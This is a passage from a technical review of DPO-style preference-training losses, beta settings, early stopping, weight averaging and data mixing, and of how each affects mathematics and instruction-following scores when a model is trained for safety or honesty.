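A correct response can also be a bad example if its style is unfamiliar to the model. Lin and Han (2026), in *Surgical Post-Training*, ran SFT on Qwen3-8B with correct mathematics solutions written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model's average score on six mathematics tests fell from 46.8% to 41.0%. When they used Qwen's own correct solutions instead, the average rose slightly, from 46.8% to 47.3%. Training on Gemini's solutions also lowered scores on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, from 83.0% to 79.6% for Qwen and from 73.6% to 62.1% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a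 drop of about four standard errors.

Those runs used SFT alone, so their effect is probably larger than that of a small NLL term inside DPO. But the source of the chosen responses also mattered under Lin and Han's loss, which resembles DPO. On 2,000 pairs, that loss lowered Qwen's mathematics average to 44.1% when Gemini wrote the chosen solutions from scratch, and raised it to 49.0% when Gemini only corrected Qwen's mistakes.

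### A tuned weight compared with HyPO

When the researchers behind *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* searched for the best weight for the term, they were building a baseline for a loss of their own, HyPO. It addresses pairs for which the reference model gives the rejected response the higher probability. Suppose the reference model prefers the rejected response by 3 nats and training reduces this to 1 nat. The trained model still has the order wrong, but DPO counts a gain of 2 nats, and with a beta of 1 its weight on the pair drops from 0.5 to 0.12. HyPO treats the reference model as neutral on such pairs:

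$$m_{\text{HyPO}}=\beta\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}-\max\Big(0,\;\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)\Big]$$

In the example the margin is now −1 and the weight is 0.73, so training continues to make large updates on this pair until the model ranks the two responses correctly. Even a reference model that has already been through preference training misranks about 45% of the pairs in UltraFeedback.

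The table compares the losses on Llama-3-8B. The NLL term has a weight of 0.03, the best of the five tested. The first two columns are win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, with and without a correction for answer length. The last column is the share of test pairs for which the model gives the chosen response the higher probability.

| Training | Length-corrected win rate | Raw win rate | Pairs in the right order |
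|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3% | 21.9% | 55.9% |
| DPO with the NLL term | 26.1% | 21.9% | 56.3% |
| HyPO | 28.8% | 28.5% | 60.4% |

AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 prompts, so the 1.8 points that the term adds are within the noise, and the raw win rate doesn't change. HyPO beats both in raw win rate by about three standard errors.

The paper doesn't report capability scores for DPO with the term, so the weight that best preserves GSM8K accuracy is unknown. It does report scores for DPO without the term and for HyPO on four models. The HyPO scores appear to come from the full method, which also adds a fixed margin and uses a better-trained reference model. The last column gives the average of GSM8K, MMLU and four other benchmarks.

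| Model | GSM8K before | GSM8K after DPO | GSM8K after HyPO | Six-test average, before and after HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, after SFT | 34.6% | 31.5% | 31.8% | 52.4% → 55.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 44.1% | 41.6% | 40.6% | 59.8% → 61.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, after SFT | 50.3% | 54.7% | 49.7% | 56.9% → 60.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.8% | 73.5% | 70.3% | 61.6% → 62.8% |

After HyPO, GSM8K fell below its starting score in all four models, by up to 4.5 points, and in three of them it ended lower than after DPO. The paper's conclusion that HyPO brings no additional alignment tax looks right on the averages, but there the GSM8K losses are offset by gains on TruthfulQA and the science questions of ARC-Challenge. For the Llama instruct model, those gains were 9.2 and 8.0 points. MMLU stayed within a point of its starting value throughout. HyPO keeps training on pairs that DPO would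 have stopped training on, so it may change the model more, but the paper doesn't test this explanation.

### Bounding the rejected response

*Rethinking DPO* proposes Bounded-DPO, which limits how much a model can lower the loss by suppressing the rejected response. In the DPO loss, it replaces the trained model's probability for that response with a mixture of the trained and reference models' probabilities, weighted λ and 1 − λ. Written in terms of the changes in log-probability, the margin becomes

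$$m_{\text{BDPO}}=\beta\Big[\Delta_w-\log\big(\lambda e^{\Delta_l}+1-\lambda\big)\Big]$$

The mixture can't fall below 1 − λ times the reference probability, however unlikely the rejected response becomes. The paper recommends setting λ to 0.5, which limits the contribution from suppressing the rejected response to log 2, or 0.69 nats.

| Fall in rejected response (nats) | Contribution under DPO (nats) | Contribution under Bounded-DPO (nats) | Push on the rejected response, relative to the chosen one |
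|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.69 | 0.007 |

Under DPO, the last column would be 1 in every row. Bounded-DPO almost stops suppressing a rejected response after its log-probability has fallen by about 5 nats, so the rest of the margin has to come from the chosen response.

Runs A and B from the earlier example have the same DPO loss but different Bounded-DPO losses. The loss is 2.07 for Run A, where the chosen response's log-probability fell by 20 nats, and 0.30 for Run B, where it rose by 10 nats. Run A's loss is three times the starting value. The paper also proves that if the loss on a pair never rises during training, the chosen response keeps at least 1 − λ of its original probability. In real training, the average loss over thousands of pairs can fall while the loss on one pair rises, so the guarantee doesn't cover every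 response.

If training on safety data damages mathematics by suppressing long, structured replies, the bound should reduce that damage, because the loss stops suppressing them after a few nats. However, it puts more pressure on refusals than DPO does. For a 20-token refusal that starts at −4.5 nats, the margin can reach at most 0.1 × (4.5 + 0.69), or 0.52, so the weight on that pair never falls below 0.37, whereas under DPO it could shrink almost to zero. Bounded-DPO would continue to train the refusal until its tokens were nearly certain, much as the NLL term does. Both points are inferences, because the paper doesn't include any refusal data.

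The experiments compared Bounded-DPO with plain DPO, DPO with the NLL term, and DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty only when the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. Models tested on IFEval were trained on UltraFeedback, and those tested on GSM8K were trained on UltraInteract, a set of reasoning pairs. The IFEval figures are averages of the strict and loose scores.

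| Model and test | DPO | DPO-Positive | DPO with the NLL term | Bounded-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, IFEval | 25.25% | 26.46% | 25.95% | 27.15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | 72.73% | 72.46% | 73.53% | 74.28% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 27.45% | 29.04% | 26.91% | 29.95% |

Bounded-DPO scored highest each time, but by small margins. Its 3-point lead over the NLL term on GSM8K is 1.7 standard errors if the scores are independent, and its leads on IFEval are well within the noise. The researchers ran each configuration once. They compared several values of λ on these benchmarks, but tested the NLL term only at an alpha of 1. The GSM8K results don't include the score before preference training, so they don't show whether any of the losses reduced mathematical ability.

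*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* groups DPO-Shift with Bounded-DPO as methods for reducing the influence of the rejected response.

### Changing the measure of distance

DPO derives from a training goal that penalises distance from the reference model, measured by KL divergence. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace likelihood displacement to that choice of measure. An f-divergence is a more general measure. For each response, it takes the ratio *t* of the trained model's probability to the reference model's, applies a function *f*, and averages the results over the reference model's responses. KL divergence is the case *f*(*t*) = *t* log *t*. Each suitable *f* gives its own version of the DPO loss, with the margin

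$$m_f=\beta\Big[f'\big(e^{\Delta_w}\big)-f'\big(e^{\Delta_l}\big)\Big]$$

The function has to meet two conditions. The first is that its slope *f′* goes to minus infinity as *t* approaches zero. This keeps every response's probability above zero at the optimum, which is necessary for the reward model to cancel out of the loss. Earlier work also required *f* to be convex, but Pipano and colleagues prove that this isn't necessary.

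The second condition concerns displacement. They show that the same loss also solves a different problem, in which the penalty applies only to responses that appear in the pairs, so the model can move probability to unseen responses without penalty. If one of those has at least as high a reward as the responses in the pairs, the best solution lowers the probability of every response in the pairs at least to the point where *f* is smallest. For KL divergence, that point is *t* = 1/e, or about 37% of the original probability. An *f* that is smallest at *t* = 1 or above removes this incentive.

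The argument applies to the exact optimum of an idealised problem, not to a training run. It explains why a perfect solution can involve a fall of at least one nat, but falls in practice can be far larger, at 20 or 100 nats. Pipano and colleagues also state that their condition is necessary for preventing displacement but has not been proven sufficient.

They tested one function that meets both conditions, *f*(*t*) = (log *t*)²/2, and called the resulting loss SquaredPO. Its margin is β(Δ<sub>w</sub>e<sup>−Δ<sub>w</sub></sup> − Δ<sub>l</sub>e<sup>−Δ<sub>l</sub></sup>). The exponentials make the margin extremely sensitive to falls in probability. The table shows the margin when only the rejected response's probability changes, with β = 0.01, as in the experiments.

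| Fall in rejected response (nats) | Margin under DPO | Margin under SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 7.4 |

A 4-nat fall in the rejected response's log-probability is enough to satisfy SquaredPO, while DPO at the same beta needs a fall of about 220 nats. The same 4-nat fall in the chosen response's log-probability lowers the margin by as much as the rejected response's fall raises it, so the loss strongly discourages displacement. It hardly encourages increases in the chosen response's log-probability, because a gain of 1 nat adds less than 0.004 to the margin and any further gain reduces the margin.

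Pipano and colleagues used LoRA to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's. χPO is an earlier loss whose function is smallest at *t* = 0.57.

| Passes over the data | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

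Longer training made the summaries much worse under DPO but not under SquaredPO. However, SquaredPO barely improved on the original model at any point. Chosen responses still became less likely on average under SquaredPO, though by much less than under DPO. Of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass, 99.6% kept losing it in every later pass under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO.

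These results are consistent with a loss that permits only small changes. DPO with a much larger beta would also have stopped after small changes, and might have been just as stable. Both losses used a beta of 0.01, which Pipano and colleagues describe as a standard choice for DPO, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the new divergence from the effect of a tighter limit on change.

After one pass, SquaredPO and DPO scored almost the same in chat tests, with 29.2% and 29.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 7.92 each on MT-Bench. The study doesn't report GSM8K or MMLU scores or compare SquaredPO with DPO plus an NLL term.

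### Judging each response separately

Lin and Han aimed to improve a model's mathematical ability without harming its other abilities, which is the reverse of a safety developer's problem. Their method, SPoT, changes both the training pairs and the loss.

The researchers built the pairs by collecting wrong solutions from the model and having Gemini 2.5 Pro correct them with as few edits as possible. In one pair, the model counts the rectangles in a four-by-four grid of dots by choosing two of five lines in each direction, and gets 100. The corrected solution uses four lines in each direction, which gives 36. The researchers dropped any pair in which more than 60% of the corrected solution was new, which left about 4,000 pairs for Qwen3-8B.

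The loss scores each response on its own instead of comparing the two:

$$\ell=-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta_w-\delta)-\log\sigma(\delta-\beta\Delta_l)$$

In the simpler version, δ is 0. A fall in the chosen response's probability then raises the loss, however far the rejected response's probability has fallen. Run A has a loss of 2.13, above the starting value of 1.39, and Run B has a loss of 0.36.

In the other version, δ is a running average of βΔ over both kinds of response. This keeps the first part of the loss from fading too early, but it can remove the protection. δ would be −4 if every pair changed as in Run A and −1 if every pair changed as in Run B, but the loss would be 0.25 in both cases. This didn't happen in Lin and Han's runs, where the chosen responses gained more probability with the running average than without it.

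They also tested why SFT harms other skills. Their control, Reward-SFT, trains only on the corrected solutions, as SFT does, but minimises −log σ(βΔ<sub>w</sub>). This loss raises the solution's probability less strongly as that probability grows relative to the reference model, an effect they call an "elastic tether". The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. In the Connect4 task, the model must find winning moves in the board game.

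| Training | Six mathematics tests | Connect4 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 10.9% | 83.0% |
| SFT on corrected solutions | 50.5% | 14.1% | 80.0% |
| Reward-SFT | 45.3% | 35.2% | 83.7% |
| DPO | 46.9% | 31.8% | 84.7% |
| SPoT, δ at 0 | 51.5% | 31.1% | 85.8% |
| SPoT, δ as running average | 52.1% | 36.0% | 84.8% |

SFT lowered IFEval even though the training solutions stayed close to the model's own writing. None of the losses with a reference model lowered it, and Lin and Han conclude that the reference model protects earlier skills. This is relevant to the NLL term, which is an SFT loss without a reference model. However, SFT ran at five times SPoT's learning rate, which could explain part of the difference, and a 3-point change on IFEval's 541 prompts is not much larger than the noise. The pattern was similar on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where IFEval was 73.6% before training,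 68.6% after SFT on corrected solutions and 73.2% after SPoT.

Oddly, Reward-SFT more than tripled the Connect4 score while mathematics performance got slightly worse. A change in how the model interprets the board or presents its moves seems more likely than better planning.

SPoT beat DPO on mathematics by about 5 points when trained on the same pairs, but it is hard to apply to refusals. A short refusal shares almost no text with the unsafe instructions it replaces, so the 60% filter would discard nearly every such pair. The loss would also do little to slow training on a refusal as its probability rises. If the refusal's log-probability can rise by only 4.5 nats, the weight on its half of the loss never falls below 0.39 at a beta of 0.1. Honesty pairs are a better fit because an editor can often replace one invented claim with an admission of doubt and leave the rest of the answer unchanged.

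### How fairly each loss was compared

A new loss has to beat a well-tuned NLL term, not just plain DPO, to be worth the trouble of adopting it.

| Loss | Compared with DPO plus an NLL term | Weight of the term | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyPO | Yes | Best of five for AlpacaEval 2.0 | Six benchmarks, but not for the NLL baseline |
| Bounded-DPO | Yes | Alpha of 1 only | IFEval and GSM8K |
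| SquaredPO | No | – | None beyond chat tests |
| SPoT | In an appendix, not in the main results | A published DPO-plus-SFT recipe | Mathematics, science, Connect4, IFEval and others |

The benefit of the NLL term depends heavily on the experimental setting. In the Bounded-DPO study, adding the term at an alpha of 1 did no better than plain DPO on GSM8K. Pang and colleagues, who had tuned the weight and used a far larger model, saw an 11-point gain from the term at the same nominal alpha. A single run at one alpha is therefore a weak baseline.

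## Limiting how far the model moves: beta, training length and weight averaging

Some of the losses in the previous section may protect a model mainly by limiting how much it changes. Developers can also limit change without a new loss by raising beta, lowering the learning rate, training for fewer steps, or averaging the tuned model's weights with the original ones. All of these can weaken the behaviour that the preference pairs teach, so a higher mathematics score alone doesn't show that a setting is better.

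### What beta controls

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, beta sets how strongly the model is penalized for moving away from the reference model, because the training objective is the reward minus beta times the KL divergence from that model. In the DPO loss, beta only multiplies a log-probability gap, Δ<sub>w</sub> − Δ<sub>l</sub>, to give a margin, and there is no KL penalty.

If people prefer the chosen response 95% of the time, the DPO loss is lowest when σ(margin) is 0.95, which means a margin of ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. The gap must then be 2.9 divided by beta. The last column of the table assumes that the whole gap comes from lowering the probability of a 200-token rejected response.

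| Beta | Gap needed (nats) | Average fall in each rejected token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.9 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 29 | 14% |
| 0.01 | 294 | 77% |

Most datasets contain only one label per pair, so the loss keeps falling as the gap widens and has no minimum at 95%. The gaps in the table therefore show roughly where a pair's influence on training becomes small.

### Why beta gives no guarantee on other prompts

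Because the loss covers only the training pairs, a large beta limits how far training needs to separate two replies to a harmful request, but it does not limit how much the model's answers to a GSM8K problem change. Even on the training pairs, beta affects only the gap between the two replies, so both can still become much less likely, as in Run A.

*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that a model trained with DPO can have an unbounded KL divergence from the reference model, because DPO enforces closeness only on the responses in its data. Reinforcement learning measures divergence on responses sampled from the model during training, so it can penalise a bad response that gains probability. But it samples responses only to the training prompts, so its penalty doesn't directly protect arithmetic either when the model is trained on refusals.

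### Experiments that vary beta

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) published an early systematic study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses, each with seven values of beta. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

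As the KL divergence grew, the win rate first rose and then fell. The researchers fitted this with a formula from earlier work on reward models, *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*), where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence and *a* and *b* are constants. The curve peaks where log *d* equals *a*/*b* − 1. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in *d* did about as well, so the exact formula is uncertain. The 1B model moved further than the larger ones at the same settings and got worse sooner.

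These results show that moving the model too far can harm even the behaviour that the preference pairs are meant to train. They don't show what happens to other skills, because the study measured only summary quality.

*Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) used DPO to train a "policy patch", a small add-on to a language model, and measured both a safety behaviour and the side effect on fluency. It measured fluency by perplexity, which is lower when text is more predictable.

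| Beta | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 0.24 | about 10.8 |
| 0.3 | about 0.12 | about 13.2 |
| 0.7 | slightly lower | above 14 |

A larger beta made the model safer and less fluent, the opposite of what a tighter limit on movement should do. Other papers also describe beta this way, including *SP²DPO* (2026), which associates larger values with stronger updates and smaller ones with "tighter anchoring to the reference distribution". Beta's effect on the size of training steps may explain part of this disagreement.

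*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) reports the densest sweep of beta and also treats a larger beta as more pressure. It tested 13 values from 0.0005 to 0.1 on three base models with about 7 billion parameters. Each run trained a fresh copy of the model with LoRA for 200 steps of four preference pairs each. Fourteen short probes then tested logic, arithmetic, output format, negation and resistance to false claims. A positive score means the model gives the right answer a higher log-probability per token than a wrong one. The table shows some of the results for Mistral-7B.

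| Beta | Logic | Arithmetic | Format | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | −0.40 | +2.81 | +4.44 | +4.25 |
| 0.002 | −0.64 | +2.75 | −0.13 | +5.12 |
| 0.008 | +0.16 | +2.67 | −1.11 | +3.61 |
| 0.010 | +0.04 | +2.75 | −0.90 | +3.66 |
| 0.020 | −0.02 | +2.67 | −1.17 | +3.17 |
| 0.100 | −0.38 | +2.47 | −1.24 | +2.02 |

Arithmetic scores barely changed across a 200-fold range of beta, while the format score fell sharply at the low end. Pollanen emphasises the logic score, which was positive only at betas of 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012. However, that score averages just three probes, and its standard deviation across five random seeds was about 0.13 at a beta of 0.006. Logic scores at betas between 0.008 and 0.020 differ by little more than that, so the data support a broad, shallow peak better than a narrow band with sharp edges. The results table has no row for the untrained model, so it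 doesn't show how much capability the model lost during DPO.

Pollanen also argues that a high beta does lasting damage. After 200 steps at a beta of 0.02 and 200 more at 0.01, the logic score averaged −0.12, compared with +0.29 after 200 steps at 0.01 alone. But the models trained at both values trained for twice as long, which could explain the difference. A run of 400 steps at 0.01 would test this.

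Poor settings can do obvious harm. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) tried 16 combinations of beta, learning rate and training steps on tool-use tasks. One combination improved results on the airline, retail and banking tasks. Another reduced the banking score to 0.01, and a third caused severe forgetting on the airline and retail tasks. All three settings varied, so the runs don't show which one caused the losses.

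None of these sweeps measures refusals and mathematics together. Tuning beta also can't make up for badly chosen pairs. Setlur and colleagues found that it did not fully prevent the decline from training on whole wrong solutions.

### Why a beta sweep at one learning rate can mislead

Beta also scales DPO's gradient. With plain gradient descent, a beta ten times smaller therefore makes the first steps ten times smaller.

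Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, showed that this can reverse beta's usual effect. Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B on general preference pairs with plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. The KL divergence reached 0.83 nats per token at a beta of 0.002 but only 0.54 at 0.01, as expected, since a higher beta sets a tighter limit. But at a beta of 0.0005, the model hardly moved.

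A simple model explains the pattern. Suppose a pair stops affecting training once the slope of its loss, βσ(−βΔ), falls below a small threshold τ, where Δ is the gap. Solving for the gap at that point gives

$$\Delta^*=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\!\Big(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\Big),\qquad \beta>2\tau$$

The slope starts at β/2, so if beta is 2τ or less, the model never moves. The gap is largest when beta is about 4.6τ. The table uses a τ of 0.0006, close to Kruzhilov's estimate. It shows the shape of the curve but doesn't predict exact gaps.

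| Beta | Gap when training stalls (nats) | Gap for a 95% preference (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 2,944 |
| 0.002 | 424 | 1,472 |
| 0.0028 | 464 | 1,052 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 294 |
| 0.1 | 51 | 29 |

Most developers use the AdamW optimiser, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, so a constant factor in the gradient, such as beta, mostly cancels. Kruzhilov calculates that beta cancels almost completely at values from 0.01 to 0.2. In the two AdamW runs analysed, noticeable suppression began only at betas of about 0.0001 or less, below even the range that NVIDIA searched for Nemotron-4.

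AdamW doesn't make a sweep at one learning rate fair, though, because the number of steps can also limit how far the model moves. Suppose a run has only enough steps to widen the gap by 20 nats. The margin is then 0.2 at a beta of 0.01 and 0.02 at a beta of 0.001. In both runs, the weight on each pair stays between 0.45 and 0.5, so the two models end up nearly the same. A developer might conclude that beta doesn't matter, when the runs were too short to show its effect.

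The order of tuning can also favour one beta. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) first chose a learning rate with beta fixed at 0.2, then varied beta at that rate. A beta of 0.2 performed best, by a modest amount, but the other betas might have done better if the learning rate had been tuned for each of them.

A developer also cannot choose beta by comparing losses, because half the beta with twice the gap between chosen and rejected responses gives the same loss. Kruzhilov trained one model with a beta of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001, and another with a beta of 0.02 and a learning rate of 0.0005. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but their KL divergences differed by a factor of about three and their win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by about 14 points.

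Kruzhilov proposes dividing the DPO loss by beta and subtracting a constant, which makes the loss's slope at the start of training ½ for every beta. With plain gradient descent, this is the same as ordinary DPO with a rescaled learning rate. The change makes beta sweeps easier to interpret, but Kruzhilov doesn't claim that it produces better models. The experiments used LoRA on models of up to 4 billion parameters and included no mathematics benchmark.

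### Stopping early

In Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues' study, the runs with looser limits on KL divergence often did best after training on only a quarter of the data. Their win rates then fell while the divergence kept rising. A developer who tested only the final checkpoints would have attributed the decline to beta, although a shorter run could have avoided it.

The DPO loss is a poor guide to when to stop training. In the same study, neither the loss nor the model's accuracy at ranking pairs was clearly related to the win rate. A developer therefore needs to save checkpoints throughout the run and test each one for both the target behaviour and capability.

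Early stopping and a large beta both limit the gap, but they produce different models. A large beta reduces the influence of pairs that the model already separates, while a short run with a small beta keeps the influence of all pairs nearly equal. If the learning rate falls towards zero over a full run, a checkpoint saved a quarter of the way through also misses the small final steps that a run planned for that length would include.

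### Changing beta during training

A single beta treats a dangerous reply and a slightly clumsy one as equally informative. *β-DPO* (2024) instead adjusts beta for each batch of pairs. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) gives the rule as

$$\beta_{\text{batch}}=\beta_0\,\big[1+k\,(\bar h-h_0)\big]$$

Here β<sub>0</sub> is the usual beta, *h̄* is the batch's average margin, *h*<sub>0</sub> is a threshold and *k* is between 0 and 1. If β<sub>0</sub> is 0.1, *k* is 0.6 and the average margin is 0.5 above the threshold, beta becomes 0.13. Beta is higher for batches where the model already separates preferred from rejected responses well, which limits how much further the model moves. The method also samples pairs with margins near the threshold more often, so it trains less on very easy pairs and on likely labelling errors.

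*β-DPO* adjusts beta for each batch because using a separate value for each pair can make training unstable. *SP²DPO* does give each pair its own value, but sets it before training by analysing what the pair is about.

Both methods are meant to make better use of uneven data, and neither adds a constraint on prompts outside the pairs. Changing beta also changes the gradient. In the example, the batch's gradient becomes 30% larger before accounting for the margin's effect, and AdamW can't fully cancel a factor that varies from batch to batch.

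### Averaging the weights

Developers can also reduce the change after training has finished. If θ<sub>0</sub> holds the weights before preference tuning and θ<sub>1</sub> the weights after it, the averaged model is

$$\theta_{\text{avg}}=(1-w)\,\theta_0+w\,\theta_1$$

With *w* at 0.5, each weight is halfway between its old and new values. Averaging requires no training data and little computation, so a developer can test many values of *w* from a single DPO run. The averaged model's behaviour need not be halfway between that of the two original models, which is why the method can improve the trade-off.

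Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, compared weight averaging with several other remedies for capability loss. They trained OpenLLaMA-3B to be helpful and harmless, mainly by repeatedly fine-tuning it on its highest-scoring responses. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse, while common-sense question answering improved and then declined.

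The other remedies were early stopping, penalties on weight changes, LoRA, and training the model to match its earlier outputs. All of them reduced forgetting but also lowered reward. Weight averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly all of them across the settings tested.

Lin and colleagues suggest that different tasks share features in a model's lower layers, so averaging there can combine useful features from both versions. In their experiments, averaging the lower layers improved both the reward and performance on the other tasks. They then developed a method with a separate *w* for each part of the network and extended their tests to DPO and Mistral-7B. However, their main evidence doesn't come from DPO, and their benchmarks didn't include GSM8K, MATH or MMLU.

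Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, found similar benefits when they blended base models with their released instruct versions. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Gemma-3-12B scored 42.4% as a base model and 39.8% as an instruct model. For both the 12B and 27B models, the best blend scored more than 4 points above the instruct model. Gains were marginal for the smaller Gemma models. Blending also reduced the instruct models' overconfidence.

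The best blend's advantage may be slightly inflated because that blend had the highest of several scores. Safety is a greater concern, since toxicity rose as the blend moved towards the base model. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier warn that developers must test any blend for safety again. Blending with a base model partly undoes all the later training, including instruction tuning. A developer who wanted to reduce only the effects of DPO would average the tuned model with its reference model.

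In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) found that weight averaging did not reduce forgetting in their tests. They counted the questions that a model answered correctly before a stage of training and wrongly after it, because gains on other questions can hide these losses in an average score. They then subtracted the number of such changes expected from lucky guesses. If accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70% and no wrong answers become right, their formula subtracts 2 of the 10 percentage points.

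They averaged the weights of three 7B models, Qwen2.5-Coder and the reasoning models OpenThinker and OpenThinker3, with those of the checkpoint each was trained from. Adding even a small share of the earlier weights worsened the performance of Qwen2.5-Coder and severely worsened that of OpenThinker3. OpenThinker improved slightly overall but still showed moderate forgetting.

Harmon and colleagues offer two explanations. They averaged only two checkpoints, whereas other work often merges eight or more, and their checkpoints may have been unusually far apart. The number can't be the whole explanation, because Lin and colleagues succeeded with two, as did Hu, Minixhofer and Collier. Distance is more plausible, since training on many code or reasoning examples can change the weights a lot.

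A short DPO run at a low learning rate probably changes them much less, so averaging should work better there. None of the three models in the negative result came from DPO on safety pairs, and Lin and colleagues' positive result came mostly from another method. Thede and colleagues' tests on legal models, mainly after SFT, had mixed results. Averaging preserved more of the general capability but lost some of the legal gains.

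### Choosing a setting

Each of these methods can preserve capability by weakening the target behaviour, so a fair comparison must measure both at every setting. The table gives an invented example.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 70% | 2% | 80.0% |
| Beta 0.5, full run | 90% | 3% | 79.0% |
| Beta 0.1, full run | 97% | 3% | 76.0% |
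| Beta 0.1, first quarter of the run | 90% | 3% | 79.2% |
| Beta 0.1, full run averaged with the reference model | 94% | 3% | 79.1% |

A beta of 0.5 has no clear advantage over the smaller beta. After a full run, it scores 3 points higher on GSM8K but produces fewer refusals, and stopping the smaller-beta run early gives the same refusal rate and almost the same score. The averaged model looks best here, because it refuses more harmful requests at about the same GSM8K score.

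A developer can apply the same reasoning to a real model in five steps:

1. Before training, set the required level of safety or honesty and the largest acceptable loss on each capability benchmark. For safety, include a limit on refusals of harmless requests. For honesty, include a limit on how often the model declines questions it can answer.
2. Train with several betas and several learning rates for each, and save checkpoints throughout. Average the most promising ones with the reference model at a few values of *w*.
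3. Plot every resulting model, with the target behaviour on one axis and a capability score on the other. Use a separate plot for each benchmark.
4. Discard any model that another one beats on both axes, then compare the rest at the required level of safety or honesty. If no model from a setting is at that level, use a checkpoint or an average closer to it.
5. Retrain the best few settings with new random seeds and test them on questions that played no part in the choice.

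The last step guards against choosing a setting that scored well by luck. If 20 settings are equally good and a tenth of the GSM8K answers differ between any two of them, the highest score will be about one percentage point too high on average.

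## Mixing mathematics, code and general data into preference training

A higher beta, early stopping and weight averaging all limit how much the whole model changes, so they can also weaken the safety behaviour. A developer can instead add mathematics, code or general conversation to the training data, so that the loss directly penalises a decline in those skills. OpenAI set the precedent in 2022 by mixing the pretraining objective into the reinforcement learning for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

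### Three designs

The joint loss adds SFT on separate capability examples, such as worked mathematics solutions, to DPO on the safety pairs. If 𝒟<sub>safe</sub> is the set of safety pairs and 𝒟<sub>cap</sub> the set of capability examples, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{joint}}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{safe}})+(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x',y')\in\mathcal{D}_{\text{cap}}}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\big]$$

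where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The added part has the same form as an NLL term on the chosen response, but its prompts *x′* are mathematics problems, not harmful requests.

Mixed pairs use DPO throughout. The developer adds pairs in which the chosen response is, say, a verified solution or a program that passes its tests, and the rejected response is one that fails. If these pairs make up a share *q* of the data, the loss is

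$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pairs}}=(1-q)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{safe}})+q\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{cap}})$$

Separate stages minimise one loss and then the other, for example

$$\theta_0\;\xrightarrow{\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{cap}})\;}\;\theta_1\;\xrightarrow{\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{safe}})\;}\;\theta_2$$

During the safety stage, no part of the loss covers mathematics. The joint loss and mixed pairs cover it throughout training. Under the joint loss, one small step changes the log-probability of a correct solution by approximately

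$$\eta\Big[\lambda\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(g'\cdot g_w-g'\cdot g_l\big)+(1-\lambda)\,g'\cdot g_c\Big]$$

where *g*<sub>c</sub> is the gradient of the log-probability of a capability example and the other symbols are as before. If that example is the solution itself, *g′*·*g*<sub>c</sub> is the squared length of *g′*, which is always positive. For a similar problem it will probably be positive too. An NLL term on refusals only strengthens *g′*·*g*<sub>w</sub>, which could have either sign.

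The gradient of the supervised loss also grows as the model forgets. If safety training lowers the probability of a correct token from 0.9 to 0.6, the size of the gradient on its logit rises from 0.1 to 0.4. Mixed preference pairs protect a solution less reliably, because their loss depends on the margin between the correct and incorrect solutions, which stays the same if safety training lowers both log-probabilities equally.

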